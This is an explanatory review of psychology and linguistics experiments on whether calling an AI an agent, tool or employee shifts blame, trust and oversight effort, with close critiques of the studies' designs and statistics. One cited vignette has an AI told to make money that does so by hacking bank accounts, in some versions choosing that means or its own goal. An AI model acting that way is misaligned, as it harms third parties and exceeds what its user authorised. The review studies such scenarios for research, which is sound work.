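# How describing AI as an agent, a tool or a colleague affects blame, trust and oversight

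## What is varied and what is measured

People describe the same AI system as a tool, an assistant, an agent, a teammate or an employee. When it fails, they can describe the failure as something the system did or as something people did with it. Psychologists, linguists and management researchers have run experiments on whether these word choices change whom people blame, how much they trust a system and how carefully they check its work.

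Take an invented failure. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the answer on the screen is yes, and the customer ends up in hospital. A reporter could write any of these sentences:

- The chatbot told a customer that the two medicines were safe together.
- The pharmacy used a chatbot to tell a customer that the two medicines were safe together.
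- A customer was told that the two medicines were safe together.

All of these wordings are accurate. "The chatbot told" is *agentive framing*, wording that makes the AI the doer of the action. "The pharmacy used a chatbot" is *instrument framing*, which makes people the doers and the AI their tool. The passive "was told" names no doer, so a reader who wants one has to supply it.

The sentences also differ in information. Someone who reads only that the chatbot told a customer something doesn't learn that a pharmacy was involved, and may blame the chatbot because no one else is mentioned. To isolate the effect of grammar, an experimenter has to mention the same parties in each version, for instance by writing "the pharmacy's chatbot told a customer". Critics of AI language do not always control for such differences. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues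 that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system "decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. That may well be right, but deploying a model with known limitations is also worse conduct, so the comparison changes the facts along with the wording.

### Grammar, role labels and humanlike design

A *role label* is a noun that assigns the system a social or technical role. It can vary independently of the grammar. "The pharmacy's digital employee told a customer" and "the pharmacy used its digital employee to tell a customer" have the same label, but the doer is the digital employee in the first and the pharmacy in the second. "Tool" could replace "digital employee" in either sentence. Researchers who study people working with machines disagree about which label fits, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a set of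 essays on that question.

*Anthropomorphic design* means giving the system itself humanlike features, such as a name, a voice or the use of "I". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) lists the chat interface and the use of "I" and "me" among the design choices that create the illusion of a conversation partner. The pharmacy could name its chatbot Rosa and give it a warm voice without the reporter changing a word. *Anthropomorphic language* means writing about a system in words that credit it with human abilities or traits. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) calls the two anthropomorphization by design and by description, and tests only description. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

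Agentive framing often comes with anthropomorphic language, but it doesn't have to. "The pump flooded the cellar" makes the pump the agent without implying that it has a mind.

Experiments often change several of these things at once. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers identical draft documents and varied what they were told about where the drafts came from. In one version a finance manager reads "you used an AI tool". In another, the manager reads "ALEX-3, your AI employee, has drafted the initial budget documents". The role label changes from tool to employee, and the grammar changes from presenting the AI as an instrument to presenting it as an agent. ALEX-3 also has a name, six months on the team and a place on the organizational chart, while the tool is something the manager recently started using. Companies that introduce "AI employees"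 tend to combine these features, so the test is realistic, but a difference between the groups can't be attributed to the role label alone.

### Four classes of anthropomorphic wording

Inie and colleagues sort anthropomorphic language into four classes. *Cognizer* wording presents the system as thinking, with verbs such as know, believe and decide. *Agency* wording uses action verbs that suggest some intention or independence, such as collect, monitor and choose. *Biological metaphors* describe software as having neurons, synapses or a brain. *Communicator* wording describes users asking the system things and the system telling them things. To test the classes, they wrote short pitches for fictitious products, each in a humanlike and a rewritten version.

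| Class | Humanlike pitch | Rewritten pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | A restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" | The app "creates a model of your dining inclinations" |
| Agency | A self-driving truck "always chooses the most optimal route" | The truck "is always sent along the most optimal route" |
| Biological metaphor | Court software has a "brain, whose digital neurons digest all data" | The software has a "CPU, whose algorithms process all data" |
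| Communicator | A language app "will speak back to you" | The app "will output speech to you" |

Inie and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are loose, because a computer that "decides" is both thinking and acting. Bender and Inie trace the objection to cognizer words to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

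Inie, Zukerman and Bender have since extended the scheme to eight categories. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists categories including emotion words, names and pronouns, and human role analogies such as "tutor" and "assistant". The scheme therefore treats some role labels as anthropomorphic language, which fits "tutor" but not "tool", a role label with nothing humanlike about it.

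Experimenters who remove the AI as the doer differ in whom, if anyone, they put in its place. In the truck pitch, the truck "is always sent", with no sender named. When Inie and colleagues rewrote the restaurant app for a second study, they made the user the doer ("You can use it to analyze your preferences"). Hou and colleagues, who edited published articles, changed recommendation systems from "smart engines which make predictions" into algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". All three count as non-anthropomorphic versions, but only the wording of Hou and colleagues mentions a company that might be held responsible. Other rewrites keep the AI as the doer. A finance app that "identifies" ways to save money becomes one that provides suggestions, which Inie and colleagues note is still agentive. They were removing only one class of wording at a time.

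### Blame, trust and what lies near them

*Responsibility* is a judgement that an outcome is due to someone. *Blame* adds moral criticism for a bad outcome. A reader might hold the pharmacy responsible for the wrong answer because it put the chatbot online, but not blame it if it had tested the chatbot as carefully as anyone could. *Accountability* means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. The chief pharmacist may have to explain the episode to a regulator even if every reader blames the chatbot. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. A chatbot cannot be made to pay, however much people blame it, and under strict liability a court can order a company to pay without finding it at fault.

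Liability usually also requires a causal link. Carro and Lagnado (2026) write in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that the defendant must be the "but-for" cause, meaning the injury would not have happened without the defendant's contribution. They therefore asked people about causality and blame in separate questions. A person can see a chatbot as the main cause of a harm and still think blaming it makes no sense.

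So wording could change blame without changing accountability or liability. Wiles and colleagues call one such gap the "accountability wedge". Managers may come to see an AI employee as responsible for its mistakes, but nobody can discipline it in the ordinary way, and the enforceable responsibility stays with people and the organization.

Two further judgements may explain any effect of wording. *Mind perception* is the degree to which people credit something with thinking, intending or feeling. *Perceived autonomy* is the degree to which they believe it could have chosen to act otherwise. Someone could think the chatbot has no feelings and still believe that it chose its answer freely.

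*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is acting on its output. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust from reliance and from trustworthiness, which can mean either that a system deserves trust or that people think it does. They note that some philosophers think genuine trust requires the trusted party to have motives such as good will, so people can only rely on machines. Questionnaires measure trust anyway, with questions like "Do you trust ChatGPT?", and often mix in questions about whether the system is reliable. Trust and reliance don't always match. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy but revise their judgements on its advice.

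*Oversight effort* is the work a person puts into checking an AI's output, and researchers measure it by errors caught, time spent or checks made. It doesn't always match trust. If the pharmacy has a pharmacist read the chatbot's answers before customers see them, the pharmacist might trust the chatbot but still check every line because the rules require it. A pharmacist who distrusts it might approve the answers with little checking because forty more are waiting. *Escalation*, passing work to another reviewer before anyone approves it, is harder to interpret because it may add to the pharmacist's own checking or replace it.

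### The usual experiments

Most studies of blame use vignettes, short written scenarios followed by questions. In Carro and Lagnado's basic scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rate the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on causality, blame and foreseeability (whether each could have seen the outcome coming). Vignette studies are cheap to run and allow tight control, but what people say about strangers in a story may differ from what they would do as jurors or customers.

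Some vignette studies vary the event itself. Carro and Lagnado also changed who chooses the hacking. In different versions, the user orders it, the AI picks it as a means to the user's goal, or the AI sets the goal too. Because participants are judging different events, their answers bear on how people treat an AI with more or less autonomy. They don't show the effect of a journalist rewriting a sentence about one event.

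When participants rate each party on a separate scale, blame for the AI can rise while blame for the user stays the same. Hou and colleagues instead have participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. Wiles and colleagues have managers divide 100 percentage points among themselves, their team, the organization's leadership and the AI system. In both formats, assigning more responsibility to one party means assigning less to another. To test whether people escape blame when an AI receives some of it, researchers need separate scales, or should at least recognize that the other formats build in this trade-off.

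Studies of trust usually use product pitches. Inie and colleagues showed participants pairs of fictitious products of the same kind, one described in humanlike wording and the other in the rewritten version, and asked which they would be more likely to trust. If wording makes no difference, participants should choose the humanlike version about half the time. This design measures preference between two descriptions rather than level of trust, since participants who distrust both products still have to choose, and nobody uses either one.

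Hou and colleagues used longer texts, packets of seven or eight pages, and asked for opinions about AI before and after. The effect of the wording is a difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, humanlike packet) − (after − before, plain packet)

The researchers added a separate packet of articles warning about severe dangers from AI, to check that reading can change opinions in one sitting. Without this check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the experiment could not detect one.

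Review tasks come closest to measuring oversight. Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can score how well managers check. Suppose a document has ten errors and a manager flags eight passages, six of which contain errors. Recall, the share of errors caught, is 0.6. Precision, the share of flags that were right, is 0.75. The F1 score combines the two and is about 0.67 here, so a manager can't do well by flagging everything. Managers could also escalate by asking for another review. The experimenters paid those who asked after catching less than half the errors and penalized those who asked after catching most of them. One weakness is that people who know they are in a review exercise may look harder than they would when busy at work.

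### Reading the numbers

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which version each participant sees. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in what the experimenters varied. Comparing real companies would not isolate the effect of the name, because companies choose both their AI systems and what to call them.

The *average effect* is the difference between the groups' average answers across all participants, and a *subgroup effect* is the same difference among one kind of participant. The average can hide a subgroup effect. If a label makes a quarter of managers catch 8 percentage points fewer errors and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 2 points, which a study could easily miss. But subgroups are smaller, so their effects are harder to estimate precisely, and a researcher who checks enough of them will find an apparent effect by chance. Participants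 also aren't randomly assigned to subgroups. Managers whose companies list AI agents on the organizational chart, the subgroup that interests Wiles and colleagues, may differ from other managers in many ways. Preregistration, a public record of the study's plan, lets readers compare the final analysis with that plan. The entry for the managers' experiment, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the three framings and the planned outcomes, from error detection to attitudes towards AI.

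*Effect size d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If blame ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 6-point difference is a d of 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5. They would have needed roughly 390 per group for the same chance of detecting a d of 0.2, so a small effect could exist even if a small study doesn't detect it.

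A *Bayes factor* is the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable under no effect as under the alternative. Researchers usually treat ratios below about 3 in either direction as inconclusive. Hou and colleagues chose this method because a conventional significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but cannot support it. The result depends on how large an effect the alternative assumes, so they repeated the analysis twice, once with that assumed scale halved and once with it increased by half. Even a high Bayes factor for no effect does not rule out an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

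## How the wording of an event changes who is held responsible

Experiments on AI wording build on older research about accounts of human accidents. In "The boy broke the window", the boy is the subject of a transitive verb, meaning one that takes an object. Linguists have long argued that readers assume the subject of such a sentence was aware of the event, wanted it and caused it, unless they are told otherwise, for example that the boy tripped.

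"The window broke" reports the same event with an intransitive verb, so the window is the subject and the boy is not mentioned. The passive "The window was broken" also makes the window the subject, but it implies that someone broke it. A writer can add "by the boy" to the passive sentence but not to the intransitive one.

### Mrs Smith and the candle

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) tested whether this choice of wording changes what people think of the person involved. They gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the non-agentive version, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and mention Mrs Smith reaching for her burning napkin, so a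 reader of either can work out what she did.

Students who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 in the other group. They also thought she should pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, compared with $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a medium effect.

To test whether the students charged her more only because they blamed her more, Fausey and Boroditsky told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average payment rose from $426 at the lowest rating to $974 at the highest, but the agentive wording still added $153. Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can affect a penalty directly, without first changing blame. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the students could have privately disagreed with the panel's rating.

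Their last experiment asked 589 participants about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Nearly all of them had already heard of the incident. They read either that he "tore part of the bodice" (agentive wording) or that "part of the bodice tore" (non-agentive wording), and some also watched the video, before or after reading. They then divided 100% of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. They assigned Timberlake 39% after the agentive wording and 30% after the non-agentive wording, and watching the video did not change this gap. The agentive wording also raised the average fine for him by 53%, although more than half of all answers were $0, probably because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the original fine.

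The blame that Timberlake lost went to chance, whose share rose from 34% to 43%. Jackson's share was about 27% with either wording. So when a sentence leaves out the doer, readers may see the event as more of an accident rather than blame someone else.

### How far the effect extends

Further studies in English have supported the restaurant result. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two experiments with a large sample of US residents and got the same results. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a Zagreb master's thesis that Tonković supervised, gives the effect sizes in the first experiment as 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for money, close to the originals. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and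 colleagues, 2019) also found that wording shifted judgements of both blame and money among American undergraduates.

Croatian students responded much less to the wording. In their version of the first experiment, the effect on blame was only 0.18, and the wording did not change how much they wanted Mrs Smith to pay. In the second experiment, the wording had no effect. Readers in that experiment did not rate her role in the fire as more active when she was the grammatical doer, so they seem not to have noticed the change of verbs. Tonković and colleagues also suggest that Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for accidental damage, even if they blame the guest for it.

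Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian, including one about a red shirt in a white wash, and gave them to 462 young adults. Agentive wording changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. Thirteen tests at the usual significance threshold would produce less than one false positive on average, so the effect on blame probably isn't just chance. But a writer couldn't count on it for any given accident.

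Languages might differ partly because the meaning of a verb form depends in part on which other forms speakers could have used. Spanish has a standard non-agentive way to say that someone dropped something by accident. Fausey and Boroditsky describe a case in Northern California in which a suspect used it about a woman who fell, and the English translation read "I dropped her". English speakers also use that sentence for accidents, but it doesn't specify that the event was accidental. Posavec adds that the police officer took the translation as an admission of guilt.

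A reader who sees "she toppled the candle" can reasonably suspect that the narrator thinks she was at fault, because wording can reflect how people judge an event. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined more than 22,000 accounts of personal conflicts on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers judged to be in the wrong differed from the others in how often they presented themselves as doers or used the passive about themselves. When an experiment assigns the wording at random, readers have no grounds for inferring the narrator's opinion from it, but the participants don't know that.

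The effect of the wording also depends on who is speaking. Posavec cites an experiment by Wang and McGlone (2019) on apologies, in which agentive wording made the act seem less harmful and less intentional, and made the speaker seem to accept more responsibility. Saying "I broke it" sounds like a confession, whereas saying that someone else broke it sounds like an accusation. The AI experiments below use an anonymous narrator, so they don't show how readers would take the same sentence from the company that built the system.

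### Putting a machine in the doer's place

Writers can also word an English sentence so that a thing performs the action. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) cites earlier studies in which such wording led readers to assign more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity. The paper's AI example is a pair of sentences about an invented product. In one, doctors save lives by using Scan AI, and in the other, Scan AI saves lives by enabling doctors.

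The Scan AI sentences exchange one doer for another and the doctors stay in view, whereas "The candle toppled" removes Mrs Smith as the doer and puts nobody responsible in her place. Any responsibility the doctors lose could go to the machine, to whoever built it, or to nobody.

An art sale prompted the best-known early test of this effect. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning system, for $432,500. Christie's said the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence". The money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, an artist and programmer whose code Obvious appears to have reused with little change, received nothing.

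*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing software as a tool or an agent changes who is held responsible. Participants read one of the two descriptions in an account of an image with four human contributors: a crowd who uploaded photographs, a technologist who wrote the software, an artist who worked with it, and a curator who chose the final image. They rated the responsibility of each contributor and of the software on separate scales from 1 to 7. They also divided $400,000 among the humans, as an award if the work had sold well or as a fine if it had broken copyright law.

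Describing the AI as an agent raised the responsibility participants assigned to the AI and the technologist, and lowered the artist's. The published test statistics imply effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Participants also shifted money from the artist to the technologist, and this effect was larger, perhaps because they could only give to one person by taking from another. The pattern was the same for awards and fines. Participants still held the artist most responsible overall. The printed p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's rise is wrong. It doesn't fit its test statistic, and *Perceptions of Agency* (Epstein, 2019), the master's thesis in which the experiment first appeared, gives 0.013.

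In this experiment, blame and credit moved from a system's user to its developer, rather than away from people altogether. But the two descriptions given to the 317 participants, which the thesis prints in full, differ in much more than wording.

| | Tool description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the software | ImageBrush | SARA |
| Who plans the artwork | The artist | SARA, "with minor help from an artist collaborator" |
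| Who collects the photographs | The artist | SARA |
| What the software contributes | It "executes simple commands" | It creates the image and puts it into the scene |

The artist does less work in the agent description, so participants had good reason to assign her less responsibility. The technologist may have been assigned more because he built a neural network that plans pictures, rather than the image editor he built in the tool description. Epstein acknowledges in the thesis that the agent description changed what the AI does, and Epstein and colleagues say in the published version that they could not separate the effect of agent-like behaviour from that of humanlike language. The result is better evidence about how people assign responsibility when a system has more autonomy than about how they assign it when the same system is described differently.

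In another experiment in the thesis, with 799 people, Epstein tested whether listing the AI among the parties who might be responsible leads participants to assign less responsibility to the humans. The stories were about art, self-driving cars, criminal justice and healthcare. The total responsibility assigned to the humans changed little when the AI was listed. The Bayes factors favour no difference in healthcare (6.5) and criminal justice (4.4) but are inconclusive for art (2.6) and cars (2.1). So, at least in medical and legal stories, listing the AI doesn't seem to distort the answers about people.

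### Dr. A.I. and the company behind it

Petersen and Almor came closer to describing one event in two ways. In their story, a language model called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who follow the advice are hospitalized, and one dies. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice using "what it knew" about its users, and "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, a company called Health A.I. "created" the model, the advice draws on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

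The two versions match closely but not exactly. Only the agentive version calls the recommendation an error, and only the instrument version describes the user data as the company's. Neither version describes the company as making the harmful recommendation. The instrument version puts the recommendation in the passive but still has Dr. A.I. generate it, so the contrast is weaker than it would be with "Health A.I. used a language model to recommend a dangerous cure". Both versions end with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which could lead readers to hold the company responsible whatever the wording.

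Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina. They dropped 35 who did not finish or who couldn't recall the story, which left 122. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on scales from 1 to 100, and how much experience they had with AI. The averages barely moved:

| Party | Agentive wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
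|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor argue that these averages are not very informative, and they have a point. Ratings of the AI piled up at 0, 50 and 100. If one wording pushed some readers to 0 and others to 100, the average could stay put while opinions changed a good deal. They therefore used an ordinal model, which treats a rating of 80 as higher than one of 70 but doesn't assume that the gap is the same size as the gap between 20 and 10. In simplified form it is:

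log-odds of a higher rating = a × wording + b × experience + c × (wording × experience)

In this model, the effect of wording is a + c × experience. The last term, the interaction, lets the effect vary with the reader's experience.

Petersen and Almor found that students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible under the agentive wording, but students with more experience did not (interaction p = 0.032). The overall effect of wording on the AI's responsibility fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Students held the company less responsible under the agentive wording (p = 0.036), especially if they had more AI experience (p = 0.015). Petersen and Almor found no effect on the patients' responsibility. They conclude that agentive language can lead even experienced people to hold AI companies less accountable.

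The company result is hard to reconcile with the averages, which are nearly 3 points higher for the company under the agentive wording. When a model includes an interaction, the coefficient a is the effect of wording for a reader whose experience score is zero, not the average effect, unless the researchers shift the scale first. In the AI model, a is negative and c is positive. These signs fit the reported result only if a negative a means that inexperienced readers assigned less responsibility under the *instrument* wording. The company model has the same signs, so with the same coding, inexperienced students would have held the company more responsible under the agentive wording, and the difference would have shrunk and then reversed as experience grew. Since most of the students had little experience, this reading also fits the averages. The data are public, so another researcher could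 check this, but until someone does, the study is weak evidence that agentive wording helps companies.

The AI result is more coherent, but it rests on few people. Groups of 57 and 65 are usually large enough to detect a medium effect, like the one Fausey and Boroditsky found with Mrs Smith, but not a small one. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −12 to +13 points for the difference in AI responsibility, so a shift large enough to matter in practice is still possible in either direction. Interactions are even harder to estimate, because an estimate of how much an effect differs between two halves of a sample is about half as precise as an estimate of the effect in the whole sample. Petersen and Almor also tested three outcomes, and a standard correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The interaction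 for the AI would then no longer be significant, and the interaction for the company would only just be significant.

Petersen and Almor defend their sample size by showing that their measure of effect size changed by less than 0.02 over the last fifteen students. But an estimate always changes less as a sample grows, because each new person makes up a smaller part of the sample, and the estimate can still settle on a wrong value. The measure also covers the whole model, including the link between experience and AI responsibility, which is much stronger than anything involving wording, so the measure's stability is weak evidence about the framing effect.

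The exclusions could also have affected the results. The analysis excluded one student for recalling that "An online Dr. passed out a medication", a mistake a reader might make if the agentive wording had a strong effect. If the agentive version produced more of these mistakes, the analysis left out some of the people whom the wording affected most.

### Companies, technologists and users

The two experiments appear to disagree about the people who build AI, but their stories give the builders different roles. When the AI was described as an agent, Epstein and colleagues found more responsibility for the technologist, while Petersen and Almor found less for the company, Health A.I. The technologist writes software that somebody else uses, whereas Health A.I. builds its model and releases it to the public, with no hospital or doctor in between.

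The two stories also differ in grammar. In the art story, the agent description makes SARA the doer instead of the artist, while the technologist creates the software in both versions. In the medical story, the company has the more active part in the instrument version, and Dr. A.I. replaces it as the doer in the agent version. Both published results would make sense if agentive wording mainly protects whoever would otherwise have been the doer, who might be a user in one story and a developer in another. This is only a guess, and given the doubts about the company result, there may be no disagreement to explain. A better test would have one company build a system and another use it, keep the facts fixed, and vary only which company, if either, appears as the doer.

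*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University study, used a similar medical story and found that the style of narration made no significant difference to blame or trust. In the story, an advisor on a healthcare platform gives incorrect advice and a user loses money. Participants read about an AI advisor described in humanized language, an AI advisor described in mechanical language, or a human advisor. Whether the advisor was human did make a difference, and participants blamed the human less than the AI. The study varied anthropomorphic language more than who was presented as the doer, so it doesn't directly contradict Petersen and Almor. But it does suggest that what people believe the advisor is matters more than how a writer describes it. Hou and colleagues, whose humanlike and plain packets differed in much the same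 way, also found no shift in how readers ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility.

The Vanderbilt study found that participants who credited the AI with deeper human qualities, the kind a reader has to infer, blamed the platform less. But the study did not assign those beliefs at random, so people already inclined to excuse the platform may have been more willing to attribute those qualities to its AI.

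### Whether experience protects readers

Petersen and Almor think that wording mainly affects people who lack a clear idea of how AI operates. They start from the theory that people treat machines as persons, with goals and beliefs, because it helps when they can't predict a machine from its mechanism. Someone who knows little about chatbots will therefore tend to accept the text's description of one, whether as an advisor who tried and failed or as a product that malfunctioned. Someone who already thinks of a chatbot as a mechanism has less need for either description.

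This would explain why only the inexperienced students held Dr. A.I. more responsible under the agentive wording. It doesn't explain why, as Petersen and Almor report, experienced students let the company off more than inexperienced ones did. They suggest that experienced readers saw the AI as the cause but were unwilling to blame a machine. If so, experience would protect the AI from blame without making anyone more likely to blame the company, which is not the protection that critics of AI language have in mind.

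The sample also had few people with enough AI experience to test the idea. Students rated their AI experience at 19.8 out of 100 on average, half rated it at 10 or below, and the most common answer was 0. In Petersen and Almor's plots, the "high experience" group is the 42 students above that average, mostly first- and second-year undergraduates. The study doesn't show how software engineers would respond. Students' scores on a separate questionnaire about how readily they see human qualities in animals, machines and nature did not predict how responsible they held the AI, although the theory suggests they should.

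Research on factory robots gives some support to Petersen and Almor. In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) gave inexperienced factory workers different descriptions of a robot designed to work alongside people. In the humanlike version, the robot was Paul, who "waits patiently" during the lunch break. In the technical version, it was UR-5, which someone switches to idle mode. The workers saw Paul as more humanlike. In a 2023 study of technology students, the same researchers found no such difference and suggested that the students' greater experience with robots might be the reason.

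They also pointed out that the two studies used somewhat different methods. Another possible explanation comes from the first study, where the humanlike description increased the workers' trust only when they saw the robot as a partner and not as a competitor for their jobs. A student has no job for Paul to take, so the two groups may have reacted differently because the robot meant something different to them, whatever they knew about how it worked. Both studies measured how people see and trust a robot, not whom they blame when it fails.

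*Linguistic Framing of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared experts with laypeople, found contrary evidence. Participants rated their trust in fictitious AI products, and both groups trusted a product more when its AI was described as supporting people than when it was described as deciding or controlling. Expertise affected the ratings less than either the wording or the type of product did. This result also concerns trust rather than responsibility. A system that decides is arguably a different product from one that supports, so experts may have been responding sensibly to what they saw as a real difference.

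None of these studies randomly assigned which participants had experience. A researcher could do this by teaching a random half of the participants how a language model produces its answers, then giving each participant one of the two versions of the Dr. A.I. story.

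## Why a system seen as an agent attracts blame, and whether others then escape it

Petersen and Almor found signs that inexperienced readers hold an AI more responsible when a story presents it as an agent. Even if that finding holds up, it's unclear why seeing an AI as an agent would lead readers to blame it. They might think the AI did more to cause the harm, that it has something like a mind, or that it was free to act differently. Each belief leads to different predictions about when people will blame a system and whether they will then blame the people around it less.

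### Three possible links

*Causal contribution* is the simplest link. In the pharmacy story, the customer took the two medicines because of the chatbot's answer, so a reader may hold the chatbot responsible as they would hold a frayed cable responsible for a fire, without thinking it has a mind. Philosophers and psychologists often assume that responsibility and blame apply only to certain agents, and *Crossed Wires* (2022) examines whether ordinary speakers share that assumption. If blame depends on causal contribution, people should blame a system more when it does more to produce the harm, and giving it a name or a hobby should make no difference.

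Psychologists usually divide *mind perception* into seeing something as able to think (be aware, plan, decide), which they call "agency", and seeing it as able to feel (pain, pleasure, emotion), which they call "experience". Something that thinks can foresee harm, and blaming something makes more sense if it can feel remorse. If perceiving a mind affects blame in this way, we would expect people to blame a chatbot more when it seems to have more of a mind, even if it gives the same answer.

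In the case of *perceived autonomy*, blame depends on who made the choice. A chatbot that composed its own answer should attract more blame than one that repeated an answer a pharmacist had typed in.

The links are hard to separate in practice. Questionnaires about thinking often include questions about whether the system can make intentional decisions, which is close to asking about autonomy. Some researchers also treat blame as evidence that people see a machine as an agent, so they can't then use that perception to explain the blame. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and includes blame as an indicator of perceived moral agency, because few researchers have measured that perception directly.

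### A warning system that people call a tool

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied a system with very little independence. Their 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that communicated either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The scenarios varied in whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible.

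When the car crashed, participants rated the assistant 47 points higher and the driver 28 points lower if the assistant was active rather than inactive. When the car avoided the crash, an active assistant's rating was 137 points higher and its driver's was 43 points lower, which left the two about level. It made no difference whether the assistant used a voice or a vibration. In every version, participants strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool.

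So people can call an AI a tool and still give it some of the responsibility, though they gave it little after a crash. When the assistant was inactive, the AI scored 143 points lower than the driver, who could score at most 100, so the AI scored at most −43. Adding 47 points brings the AI to at most 4, near the neutral midpoint. On average, participants went from firmly denying that the AI was responsible to being undecided at best.

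Causal contribution could explain all of these differences, since an inactive assistant contributes nothing. It could also explain why the AI received more credit than blame, since a warning changes the outcome only if it prevents the crash. Longin and colleagues offer another explanation: people also hold human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

To test whether the AI itself mattered, the researchers gave 194 other people the crash story with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. The device's rating, unlike the AI's, didn't rise when it was active. The device played the same part as the AI had, so causal contribution can't easily explain the difference.

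Longin and colleagues also conclude that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility, but their evidence for this is weaker. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary device (95% confidence interval 6 to 29) and by 28 points with the AI (17 to 38), and the two intervals overlap a good deal. The smaller drop was not statistically significant in their model, but that doesn't show that the two drops differ. They also ran the two versions as separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to read about the AI or the ordinary device.

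### Thinking, feeling and an AI called Tony

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, both systems only warned a human driver. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) used accidents in which the machine itself injures someone. In one story, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that the machine is moving goes through the worker's shoulder. The story calls the machine "an autonomous fabrication robot" half the time and "a fabrication machine" the other half. Nothing else changes, so this is one of the cleaner tests of a role label.

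The 145 participants each read eight stories from a set of 24. They blamed the "robot" 0.29 points more than the "machine" on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated its capacity for thought 0.27 points higher. A second study with 143 people found similar differences. It also included questions about feeling, but participants credited both robots and machines with almost none, so feeling can't explain the extra blame. When Dawtry and Callan adjusted for the ratings of thought, the label's effect on blame fell by about half in both studies.

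They take this as evidence that people blame robots because they see them as able to think. But one of the three questions in their blame score asked whether the machine "caused this accident to happen", and one of their questions about thinking asked whether it could influence outcomes. Some of the overlap between the two scores may therefore arise because both include a question about causation. Readers could also learn from the word "autonomous" that the robot runs without an operator. Comparing only "robot" with "machine" would have left out that information.

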